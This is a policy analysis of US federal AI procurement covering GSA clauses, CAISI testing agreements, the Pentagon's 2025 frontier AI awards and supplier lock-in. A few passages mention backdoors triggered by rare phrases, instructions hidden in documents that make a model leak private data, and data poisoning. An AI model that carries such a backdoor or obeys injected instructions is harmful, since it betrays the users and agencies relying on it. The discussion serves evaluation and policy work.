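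Another part of the March draft could have made safeguards a disadvantage by prohibiting some of the refusals they produce. It gave the government a license to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing tasks because of a supplier's own policies, though it didn't require the supplier to retrain its model. These two terms were close to what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. GSA removed them in June but kept a requirement from the same draft that suppliers tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken a model's safety guardrails.

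The language on ideology comes from a July 2025 executive order requiring agencies to buy only models that follow the "unbiased AI principles". The order makes a model's behavior a condition of purchase, but the principles concern truthfulness and political neutrality, so a model could satisfy them and still be good at helping someone write malicious software.

Critics also worry about how officials will judge ideology. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears officials could use the phrase as a pretext for refusing to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter final text still leaves some opportunity for abuse, but "less opportunity for political weaponization" than the earlier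 drafts.

Under the June revision, the government had to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as a reason for acting against a contractor. Keeping a test secret stops companies from training their models to pass it, but also makes the test harder to challenge. McSherry's concern is reasonable because the final clause lets the government suspend a model at any time. But GSA removed Claude in February without citing any test, so officials didn't need this clause to exclude a supplier for political reasons.

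### The White House's voluntary approach

President Trump considered a tougher testing policy before he signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. Trump added the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the order's consultation process.

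Some people involved wanted to make the testing mandatory. A source told Axios that David Sacks, an influential outside adviser to the White House, secured both the voluntary approach and the shorter period (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The order doesn't make participation a condition of federal sales. Participation could still help a company indirectly if a strong result in the NSA's tests brought its model to the attention of agencies that defend networks. This is speculative and hard to check because the framework is unpublished.

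In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu criticizes the order for having the NSA's director both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. Early access to these models goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, but the order has no public criteria for choosing them.

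Liu proposes that federally funded research centers assess the evaluation standards and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP. One advantage over FedRAMP is that the companies under review wouldn't pay the centers. The extra step would take time and money, but Liu thinks both would be manageable because the centers already have Pentagon contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

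OpenAI called for the government to go further than the order by requiring CAISI to test the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The requirement would apply to release to anyone, including private customers. If Congress adopted it, every developer of such models would have to take part, so a testing agreement would no longer set one company apart from its main competitors. Companies that already work with CAISI might have an easier time at first.

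The White House's next initiative relied more on private checks. On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and create board committees to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text allowed for these steps to become law later.

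None of these orders, agreements and contract terms requires a company to have a CAISI evaluation before selling to the government, or gives it extra credit in a competition for having had one. Such a rule could still exist elsewhere, because Congress can attach purchasing conditions to defense and spending bills, and the White House budget office can issue directives to agencies.

### Chinese models

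Government tests could also affect purchasing by removing competitors. CAISI has evaluated models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and in his 2025 statement Lutnick told it to look for hidden backdoors in foreign adversaries' systems. If the government banned a foreign model because of what CAISI found, American companies would have one less rival for federal business.

GSA's clause restricts foreign AI based on who develops or controls it, regardless of its test results. The March draft prohibited any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. That would have covered a French or Canadian model as well as a Chinese one, and even an American product with a single foreign open-source component. The draft didn't cite a CAISI evaluation as a reason for the ban.

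GSA relaxed the ban in June after industry criticism. Contractors could use incidental foreign components, such as open-source software or published research, if they introduced no risk of foreign control. Under the final clause, a main contractor doesn't have to pass the limits on origin and control down to open-source components or "fully open" models. A model counts as fully open only if its developer publishes its design, weights, code and training data.

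This exception doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights. That probably excludes the best-known Chinese models, whose developers generally release the weights but not all the training data. The security argument for the distinction is that an outside expert with the code and data can look for signs that someone deliberately trained a fault into the model, which is much harder with the weights alone.

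CAISI's evaluations could become more important for these models because testing is one of the few ways to check them. An official could cite a bad result when rejecting a product built on a Chinese model, or a contractor could cite a good one to defend the product. But a test can miss a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase, and it can't show who controls the developer. GSA's limits on foreign AI protect American companies from some competition whether or not those companies have testing agreements.

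## Does testing cooperation help a company win contracts?

Even without a rule that rewards it, cooperation with CAISI could help a company win contracts if officials are more comfortable buying from a company whose models government specialists already know. The evidence for this informal effect is thin.

### The argument

The full argument has four steps:

1. Testing brings a company's staff into contact with government specialists and gives the company a reputation for taking risks seriously.
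2. Purchasing officials value those contacts and that reputation.
3. The company wins contracts that it would otherwise have lost, or wins them sooner.
4. The contracts give it more reason to cooperate with testers, which improves its chances of winning the next contract.

If all four steps hold, the first companies to sign testing agreements have an advantage that grows over time.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) comes closest to a scholarly argument that testing cooperation helps companies win contracts. It argues that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from safety engineering and given them looser meanings. As a result, the paper says, a model can appear to meet military standards without being checked against them, which makes it easier for the military to adopt.

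Their argument depends on a risk threshold, a level of risk above which someone has to act. Their example comes from Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, who suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk and check it against a limit like that. In 2024, the American and British institutes reported how many hacking challenges a model solved, but they set no pass mark. A low score suggests that the model is of little use to a hacker, but a commander can't use it to estimate how often the model will misidentify a target.

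Khlaaf and Myers West wrote before the Pentagon's 2025 awards, and they don't trace any particular contract to a test. But their account fits the clause in the 2025 contracts under which the Pentagon paid AI companies to forecast risks.

In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write that industry leaders increasingly help make policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake. Toh and Ayoub also argue that companies that present themselves as uniquely qualified to supply military AI have added to the pressure for shortcuts in testing. If so, companies may gain more from persuading the military to test less than from cooperating with testers.

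*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, similarly warns that companies may come to feel obliged to join the NSA's voluntary testing program, and that the "trusted partners" who get early access to the strongest models could become a privileged tier. This may prove right, but the program began in June 2026, so it can't explain contracts from 2025.

### What the companies say

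Anthropic has made the most direct connection between safety work and government sales. When it announced its Pentagon contract in July 2025, Anthropic said its "rigorous safety testing, collaborative governance development, and strict usage policies" made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. It didn't say whether it meant its own testing or the government's. Seven months later, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over those usage policies.

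OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan told DefenseScoop that her company's contract ceiling reflected the Pentagon's trust, but she didn't attribute that trust to any test. Microsoft did link trust to testing when it signed its testing agreement in May 2026. It called testing "essential to building trust and confidence" in advanced AI, according to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*. But it meant trust in the technology generally and didn't mention government sales.

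Google explained its Pentagon award by pointing to its earlier work for the Navy, the Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, and to its approvals to host secret and top secret data (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). Kelly promised "responsible AI solutions" but did not mention safety testing.

These statements show what each company thought would impress a customer. Anthropic had a testing record to advertise and Google had a cloud business, so each may just have been describing its own strengths.

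### The case for preferring a tested supplier

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed that the government award contracts only to developers that had completed a pre-release evaluation and received "a greenlight for release". Brad Carson, the group's president, sent the letter to Trump on May 11, six days after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

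An agency that knows a model's faults can avoid using it for work where they matter most, or choose another model. For example, if testers find that instructions hidden in a document can make a model reveal private data, the agency can keep that model away from sensitive files. If the agency relied on the supplier's description instead, it might discover the problem only after a leak.

To spare small companies, Carson's proposal would cover only developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past year or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. He also proposed that reviewers from a government body step aside when that body is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. Such a rule would matter for Anthropic, because the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and its parent department, the Pentagon, is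 fighting the company in court.

Khlaaf also wants the military to examine what it buys. In comments about the 2025 awards, republished by the AI Now Institute, she said that an independent assessment of companies' claims "has always been an existing core requirement" for military systems. She and Carson disagree more about which tests should count than about whether to test. The Pentagon may not be ready to compare suppliers through testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says the Pentagon lacks "standardized, enforceable AI safety benchmarks", so officials would have no common scale for choosing the safer of two models.

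CAISI is also small for the job Carson has in mind. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which calls for compulsory vetting, puts the center's budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little to assess models reliably. If agencies could buy only from companies that CAISI had evaluated, a backlog there could keep new suppliers out, much as FedRAMP's slow reviews did.

These are proposals for how the government should buy AI. If the government already chose contractors based on testing, Carson would have had less reason to ask it to.

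### The order of events

The table compares the four companies that won the Pentagon's frontier AI contracts in 2025 with two others that reached government deals without announcing a testing agreement.

| Company | First US testing agreement | First announced direct Pentagon award for its models | First OneGov AI deal | Agreement for classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 | None of its own; available through Palantir from November 2024 |
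| OpenAI | August 2024 | June 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Google | May 2026 | July 2025 | August 2025 | Reported in April 2026 |
| xAI | May 2026 | July 2025 | September 2025 | Reported in February 2026 |
| Perplexity | None announced | None announced | November 2025 | None announced |
| Reflection | None announced | None announced before May 2026 | None announced | May 2026 |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements about ten months before their Pentagon awards, while Google and xAI signed theirs nearly ten months afterward. CDAO gave all four the same $200 million ceiling and almost exactly the same initial funding. A testing agreement therefore wasn't a condition of the award, and companies that had one didn't get larger contracts.

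Google or xAI may have let the AI Safety Institute test models without announcing it. This is more plausible for Google, which belonged to the institute's consortium. xAI had not published the safety reports that leading developers normally release, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in NBC News' *Musk's xAI was a late addition*. xAI also seems to have joined GSA's catalog before its rivals. Mathews reports that the company announced its listing on July 14, 2025, three weeks before GSA announced the listings of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

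The best evidence that testing cooperation helps comes from the planning of the Pentagon contracts. Glenn Parham, who was CDAO's technical lead for generative AI until March 2025, told NBC News that work on the contracts began in October 2024, two months after OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements. He named both among the established companies that the planners focused on first. He said that nobody had held "a single discussion" with xAI by the time he left. Testing may have helped OpenAI and Anthropic get this early attention.

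But Parham said other things set these companies apart, namely their long-term deals with large cloud providers and their existing relationships with the military. He also said the planning followed an order from President Biden on AI and national security. This was probably the October 2024 memorandum that put the AI Safety Institute at the center of government testing. If so, the same document encouraged both testing and buying, and both would have grown even if neither had influenced the other.

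The Pentagon could also meet AI companies without the institute's help. In late 2024, it set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to spread generative AI across 15 kinds of military and office work, according to the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit. CDAO then planned an industry day for the following spring to speed up partnerships with leading AI labs. Companies could meet buyers there without having worked with safety testers.

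Scale AI sold to the military long before it worked with the AI Safety Institute. It agreed to evaluate models for the institute as an outside tester, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Scale AI, USAI Safety Institute Partner to Advance AI Model Evaluation*. Toh and Ayoub report that the Army had been buying data services from Scale since 2021, about three years before the institute opened, and had spent more than $100 million on them.

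The classified agreements of 2026 are even weaker evidence that testing cooperation helps companies win contracts. OpenAI got an agreement, but Anthropic, the other original testing partner, didn't. xAI reached its deal about ten weeks before it signed with CAISI. The Intercept reports that the 2025 prototypes became the basis for the AI tools now on classified networks, so the earlier contracts probably helped OpenAI, Google and xAI reach those networks more than any testing agreement did.

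### Do contracts lead to more testing?

Google and xAI signed their testing agreements after winning Pentagon contracts, which fits the last step of the argument. But Microsoft signed on the same day without having won one of the 2025 awards. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the three agreements fulfilled the administration's July 2025 pledge to have companies' models vetted for national security risks. They also came as officials grew alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

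Contracts also don't easily explain Anthropic's cooperation with testing. The company kept its testing agreement after the Pentagon excluded it, though it may have hoped to win the business back.

The briefings and exercises in the 2025 contracts strengthened the companies' relationships with the Pentagon as a buyer, but they didn't give CAISI any access.

### How little four awards can prove

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with testing agreements, both won Pentagon contracts in 2025, but this is weak evidence that the agreements helped. If CDAO had picked four winners at random from seven large American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), both companies would have been among them about 29% of the time.

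With 20 candidates, the chance would fall to about 3%, which would look much more like a pattern. CDAO hasn't published a list of applicants, so nobody outside the government knows which figure is closer. Even the lower figure would show only that the two companies shared something CDAO wanted. That could have been their testing agreements, but both also had some of the best models and partners with secure cloud systems.

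### Other explanations for the awards

Model quality explains the 2025 awards better than testing does. CDAO's call for proposals defined frontier models partly by their results on public benchmarks. NBC News reported that Grok did well on some of these, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by subject experts. Quality would also explain why the AI Safety Institute wanted to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, since evaluators learn most about new dangers from the strongest models. But quality can't explain the classified agreement with Reflection, which had not released a model for outsiders to judge.

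Existing access to government systems helps explain three of the four choices. Parham said Anthropic and OpenAI had already spent more than a year getting their software through government security review. Google could host classified data itself, and it shared a 2022 Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. All four cloud companies were later among the eight with agreements for classified networks.

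xAI had much less of this access. Parham described it as "far, far, far, far behind" the others and expected its models to take much longer to reach government users. The Pentagon replied that each company would have to get its models authorized for whatever networks its prototypes needed. CDAO was therefore willing to sign a contract first and deal with security approval later.

Political ties may help explain why CDAO added xAI late, although Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI* reports that Musk and Trump were feuding in public at the time. Morgan Plummer, policy director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told NBC News that the Pentagon benefits from working with as many organizations as possible, which is a more ordinary reason to include xAI.

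OpenAI also had personal connections to the military, which gave it ways to reach officials that didn't involve safety testing. Mulligan had been chief of staff to the secretary of the Army. Days before OpenAI won its award, its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, joined a new Army Reserve unit for technology executives, DefenseScoop reported. The other executives in the unit came from Meta, Palantir and Thinking Machines Lab, according to Toh and Ayoub. None of those three companies won one of the four contracts. The Army says the executives will have no part in its contracts with the private sector.

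The Pentagon signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 while both still restricted military use of their models, so a company's willingness to accept "any lawful use" can't explain those awards. That willingness became decisive in 2026. According to Metz (2026) in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, Anthropic had been the only company supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. It lost that position when it refused the "any lawful use" term, and the companies that accepted similar wording got agreements. The Intercept revealed that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to supply models with "minimal refusal rates", which also suggests that officials cared a great deal about whether a model would do what they asked.

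Quality and existing access are enough to explain why CDAO chose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The choice of xAI remains partly unexplained, but a testing agreement can't be the reason because xAI didn't have one.

### When reviewers found problems

If purchasing officials gave much weight to safety tests, bad results should have hurt a company's chances of winning contracts. Grok's history suggests that they often didn't. After the chatbot made antisemitic posts in July 2025, the Pentagon told NBC News that the risks of such models "did not warrant excluding" them from prototype work.

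In her March 2026 letter to Hegseth, Warren cited reports that the NSA and GSA had technical concerns about Grok. People who had reviewed it for government use said it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone plants false or biased material in the data a model learns from. The Pentagon approved Grok for classified systems anyway, and GSA continued to offer it to civilian agencies for 42 cents.

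Officials may have read these findings and decided that the benefits of another supplier outweighed them, or they may have limited what Grok could do. The known reviews also came from the NSA and GSA rather than the Commerce Department's CAISI. But if a poor review by the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, didn't rule a company out, a good CAISI result seems unlikely to have decided who won contracts.

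### The records that would settle it

The most useful documents would be CDAO's selection memoranda for the four 2025 awards, along with any notes or scores from its review of the companies' pitches. A memorandum that cited the AI Safety Institute's report on OpenAI's o1 model as a reason for the award would be strong evidence that testing helped. Memoranda that discussed only benchmarks, talent, price and security approval would seriously weaken the argument that it did. The Intercept describes the papers it obtained as contract paperwork and later amendments, and doesn't report finding any selection records.

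Outsiders would also need a list of applicants to see whether CDAO had turned down comparable companies that lacked testing agreements. In July, Warren similarly asked whether the Pentagon, in negotiating the 2026 classified agreements, had failed to reach a deal with any other companies.

Messages between CDAO and the AI Safety Institute from October 2024 to July 2025 could show whether purchasing officials asked the testers for advice. Records from after March 2025 could explain why CDAO added xAI. A company's reputation might have influenced officials who never wrote that down, so even complete records might not rule out a small effect.

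Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. If signing helps companies win business, these three should do better afterward, relative to similar companies that haven't signed. Researchers could also test this by counting orders and awards before and after that month, though they would have to account for new models, price changes and the Pentagon's search for replacements for Claude.

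## Do the contracts lock in the companies that hold them?

Holding one government contract can make the next easier to win, however the company won the first. The company may get more work without competing for it, or learn what the buyer wants before outsiders do. Its product may also become so tied into the buyer's software that replacing it would cost more than a cheaper rival would save. The AI contracts of 2025 and 2026 seem to give little lasting protection to any one model developer and more to the leading developers as a group. Most of the protection for US companies as a whole comes from separate rules on foreign AI.

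### From prototype to production without a new competition

Since 1984, federal agencies have generally had to buy through "full and open competition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026). Congress made an exception for successful Pentagon prototypes. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* (section 4022 of Title 10), the Pentagon may give a prototype's maker a production award without inviting other bids if it meets two conditions:

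- The Pentagon used competitive procedures to choose the companies for the prototype.
- Those companies successfully completed the prototype project.

For software, "production" can mean continued or wider use. The Pentagon decides whether a prototype has succeeded. Since 2022, it hasn't had to mention a possible production award in its request for prototype proposals, so a company that skipped the prototype competition may not have known that one could follow.

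If the production award could exceed $100 million, one of a few senior officials must confirm in writing that it meets the legal conditions and is essential to critical national security objectives. The official must also notify Congress's defense committees. The under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael holds, can give this approval, but the head of CDAO can't. Smaller production awards don't need it, and the threshold is about 50 times what the Pentagon initially obligated to each of its four frontier AI companies.

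Those four agreements probably meet the first condition, because contract records list them as competed. A rival could dispute this by citing the reports that CDAO had nearly chosen its suppliers before it published its May 2025 call. It's unclear whether the Pentagon has declared any of the four prototypes complete or made a production award for one.

The law allows these awards but doesn't require them, and GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) suggests that officials often choose not to use them. GAO examined 18 weapons programs that had used prototype agreements. Only two planned to use these awards to move into production, while ten had moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts. Two others planned to keep using prototype agreements, and four hadn't decided. Officials said ordinary contracts let them see a supplier's costs more clearly.

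The sample covered air defense, long-range weapons and space systems, so the proportions may not hold for AI. One of the two programs that planned to use the shortcut was a small, software-heavy Space Force project, and officials thought the shortcut suited it better than it would suit a hardware project. AI agreements may therefore be more likely to use the shortcut than missile agreements.

The Pentagon can't say how often prototypes lead to production. For fiscal 2023, it reported 48 contracts to Congress as ordinary production contracts that had followed from prototypes, but GAO found that only seven of them were ordinary production contracts.

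A company can lose even a production award. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then reduced it after technical problems. Anduril, a defense technology company founded in 2017, took over as lead contractor in 2025, according to Toh and Ayoub. But Anduril was already part of the program, because the Army had chosen it to build its software into the headset.

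Congress meant other transaction agreements to attract companies that don't usually work with the military, and a project can qualify by including one of these "nontraditional" contractors. GAO's list of such contractors includes Microsoft. Toh and Ayoub argue that the definition is so broad that startups have to compete with very large companies on the same terms.

They also write that most of the money from these agreements has gone to traditional defense contractors. GAO's figures for fiscal years 2021 to 2024 can't confirm this. Four traditional contractors directly received $8.2 billion of the $62.9 billion total, or 13%. Another $24.5 billion went to organizations that mostly pass the money on to members of industry groups, and the Pentagon's records don't always show which members received it.

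### Inside knowledge

The 2025 agreements let the four AI companies receive sets of military test questions and briefings on the Pentagon's plans, and comment on its AI strategy. Federal procurement ethics law, which also applies to prototype agreements, bars officials from leaking a competitor's bid or the government's confidential evaluation of bids before an award. A briefing on what the military hopes to buy in two years usually contains neither, so this ban usually doesn't cover it.

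The Federal Acquisition Regulation's rules on organizational conflicts of interest require contracting officers to look for unfair advantages, which can arise when a company helps write the requirements for a contract and then bids on it, or sees a rival's confidential data while working for the government. The officer can exclude the company, bar staff who have the information from working on its bid, or share the information with all bidders.

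These rules don't automatically apply to other transaction agreements. The Pentagon can write similar terms into an agreement, but it's unclear whether it did so in these four. The regulation also treats the advantage a company gains by developing a product as unavoidable, not unfair.

The Pentagon could reduce current suppliers' advantage by giving all interested companies its unclassified plans and test questions. The plans are easy to share, but test questions soon lose their value once published. As a compromise, the Pentagon could publish a few sample questions and keep the real test secret from everyone, including those suppliers.

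Companies can also gain inside knowledge by recruiting former officials. Poulson points out that Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, was on OpenAI's board when the company held its $3.5 million contract to train the command's staff. Poulson doesn't report that Nakasone played any part in the award. OpenAI didn't answer Poulson's question about how it had handled a possible conflict of interest.

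### Low prices, habits and connected software

Five companies made near-free introductory offers through OneGov in 2025, and an agency could have bought all five products for $3.14 at the prices GSA announced. Such an offer can get a whole agency used to one product before the supplier raises the price. Staff who have tried several assistants can switch between them more easily, but this doesn't help companies outside those five.

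Staff habits and connected software both make it hard for an agency to switch AI models, as they did for the Pentagon with Claude. Connected software is the bigger obstacle, because engineers write instructions, set permissions and run tests for one particular model and have to retest each connection when the model changes.

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** An agency with 10,000 users pays its current supplier $3 million a year. Two rivals each offer an equally good product for $2.4 million a year on a three-year contract. One rival is a newcomer, while many of the agency's staff have already used a product from the other.

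| Invented cost or saving | Newcomer | Familiar rival |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting and retesting 40 software tools | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Security review | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Retraining staff, at $60 an hour | $900,000 (1.5 hours each) | $300,000 (half an hour each) |
| Paying the old supplier for two more months during the change | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total cost of switching** | **$2,100,000** | **$1,300,000** |
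| Saving from the lower price over three years | $1,800,000 | $1,800,000 |
| **Net result for the agency** | **Loses $300,000** | **Saves $500,000** |

Switching saves money only if the yearly saving, multiplied by the contract's length in years, exceeds the one-time cost of switching. The newcomer loses despite charging 20% less than the current supplier. It would win only if the contract ran longer than three and a half years, and officials may not trust a forecast that long when models and prices change within months. If the newcomer were the only rival, the current supplier could raise its price to almost $3.1 million and keep the contract. The familiar rival would win at the newcomer's price, so switching costs can protect known suppliers from newcomers without protecting them from each other.

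The Pentagon's move off Claude shows that a large buyer can switch when ordered to, but not that the Pentagon would have gone to the same trouble for a 20% discount.

Contract terms can make it harder to switch companies. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials who worked on Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said they had trouble deciding which data and intellectual property rights they needed to keep later competition possible. They held a two-day meeting with legal, program and contracting staff and still wanted more training. Officials on a disaster-assessment project couldn't share their AI system's results with other federal and state agencies because they hadn't obtained the rights to do so when they signed the contract.

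Slow purchasing also helps current suppliers. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. A disaster-planning team used an existing contract because a new one would have missed its deadlines, then found it couldn't require the supplier to test the product after the award. An agency in a hurry may therefore keep an existing contract even if it would prefer another supplier or better terms.

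A buyer that depends on one supplier may also have trouble judging whether the supplier's price is fair. For some large contracts without enough price competition, the law requires suppliers to certify their costs. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has exempted licenses for Palantir's Maven software from this requirement because it treats the software as a commercial product, even though the military needs special features that make commercial price comparisons less useful. In 2025, the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which gives Army offices a convenient way to keep buying from the company.

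### Research on companies that win once

Past winners may keep winning because they already hold contracts or because they're better than their rivals. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) separates these explanations by studying Air Force research awards to small businesses. Three officials independently score each proposal, and the Air Force funds as many of the top-ranked proposals as its budget allows. Companies just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, so if the winners later do better, the award is probably the reason.

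The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won a small-business research award. The Air Force was running two kinds of competition. In "conventional" competitions, it asked for a specific technology, such as a way to measure the health of a certain electrical material. In "open" ones, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. The researchers followed the companies until January 2023.

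| Later outcome | Effect of winning a conventional award | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the small-business program | No positive effect | Up 11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | No positive effect | Up about 12 points |
| A patent | No positive effect | Up 8.9 points |
| More small-business research awards | More likely, but weak evidence | No effect |

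The last row is the study's evidence of lock-in. Winning a conventional award made a company more likely to win further awards from the same kind of program, but not more likely to sell its technology to the rest of the military. The estimate is only weakly significant, and the researchers advise caution. They also warn that the 11.4-point figure is imprecise, although the difference between the two kinds of competition held up in many checks.

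Open competitions attracted somewhat different companies, which might explain the competitions' better results. The researchers therefore looked at 507 companies that had entered a conventional competition before trying an open one. Among these companies, winning an open award still raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract, by about 15 percentage points with all controls included.

Winning an open award, worth only about $50,000, made a company considerably more likely to win later defense contracts. Howell and colleagues count this as a success because the military was adopting new technology. The same advantage could help OpenAI or Google keep out a better rival, depending on how the Pentagon writes its next call for proposals. CDAO's May 2025 call fell between the two kinds of competition, since companies could pitch their own ideas but only on certain subjects.

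The study's findings don't apply directly to frontier AI companies. The applicants had about 20 employees on average, and even a conventional award was worth only about $150,000. OpenAI doesn't need a small Pentagon award to convince investors that it has a serious product.

Growth figures in Toh and Ayoub show that new companies can break into defense. Anduril's defense revenue typically grew 143% a year between fiscal 2016 and 2025, and Palantir's grew 54%; both were among the five fastest-growing large contractors. But the ranking includes only companies that were among the 100 largest by 2025, so it leaves out newcomers that failed. Anduril and Palantir each earned a little over $900 million from defense in 2025, compared with $76 billion for Lockheed Martin.

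### Rules meant to keep competition open

The main civilian safeguard is memorandum M-25-22 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It covers contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and older contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them. Agencies have to consider lock-in at several stages:

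- **When planning a purchase,** they should look for new suppliers where appropriate and test products in realistic conditions.
- **In the solicitation,** they should ask for portable data and models, clear license terms and transparent prices.
- **In the contract,** they must include protections against lock-in, such as help with moving to another supplier or rights to code written under the contract.
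- **When they decide not to renew,** they should promptly plan how to transfer their data.

The contract must also let the agency test the product regularly, using data the supplier can't see. An agency that keeps its own tests can run them on a rival's model and compare the results.

Portable software can substantially reduce lock-in. In the invented example, tools that worked with any model would save the agency up to $400,000 in switching costs. The full amount would turn its $300,000 loss from choosing the newcomer into a $100,000 saving. Portability would do much less to reduce the newcomer's largest cost, which comes from staff habits.

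OMB also suggests that agencies give credit to suppliers that avoid spending minimums, bulk pricing and exclusive discounts. GSA's fall 2026 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic have no spending minimum, so an agency can stop using either product without paying for unused service. The earlier flat-fee deals fit OMB's advice less well, because one price for a whole agency is an extreme form of bulk pricing. GSA announced the first flat-fee deal before OMB's memorandum took effect.

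The memorandum exempts intelligence agencies and AI that is part of a national security system, a category that includes classified military networks. It therefore doesn't protect the Pentagon from lock-in in the systems where Palantir's software is most deeply embedded.

Agencies have also been slow to learn from one another. In April 2026, GAO reported that the Pentagon, GSA and the departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which data-rights terms worked. All four agreed to start. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, search engines that Google later overtook.

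Awards to several suppliers, like the Pentagon's in 2025 and 2026, protect more directly against lock-in, because officials can credibly threaten to move work elsewhere. But they do less for companies that weren't chosen. The Space Force project that planned to use the production shortcut began with prototype agreements for four teams in September 2023, and the next award is due in 2028. If the Space Force uses the shortcut, a company that missed the 2023 competition will wait at least five years for another chance at the main contract.

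In 2022, Congress made the production shortcut easier to use by dropping the need for advance notice, but it also required every part of the Pentagon with a small-business research program to hold open competitions. A later defense law required the Pentagon to set up, by December 2025, a way to track awards to small and nontraditional companies. Congress could use that data to see where the same companies keep winning, though tracking alone wouldn't open any contract to competition.

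Warren and Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced a more ambitious proposal in December 2024, the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act. It would have required the Pentagon to buy AI models and cloud services from its large suppliers competitively, and to keep control of government data. Congress didn't pass it before the session ended the next month. If such a rule also covered awards that follow a prototype, it would remove the clearest legal advantage the 2025 winners have. It would also slow the Pentagon down, and officials told GAO that saving time was the main reason to use the shortcut.

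### Who is protected?

The contracts don't protect any single model developer very well, as Anthropic's exclusion showed. Palantir, whose Maven software the Pentagon kept, is in a stronger position. Two smaller defense companies, Saildrone and Shield AI, rely on Palantir for key parts of their technology, according to Toh and Ayoub, so Palantir can benefit even when they win a contract.

The leading developers as a group have more protection. The four 2025 winners may be able to move to production without competition, and they have access to Pentagon briefings. Each also has a product that many federal employees have already tried. An outsider lacks these advantages and may also lack security authorization. But the group isn't closed, since the Pentagon added Nvidia and Reflection in 2026.

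US companies as a class have the most explicit protection. OMB tells agencies to "buy American" and maximize their use of AI developed and produced in the United States, and GSA's contract clause adds limits on foreign control. These rules help American companies whether or not they have ever sold to the government. A French developer would face them even if agencies could change suppliers at no cost.
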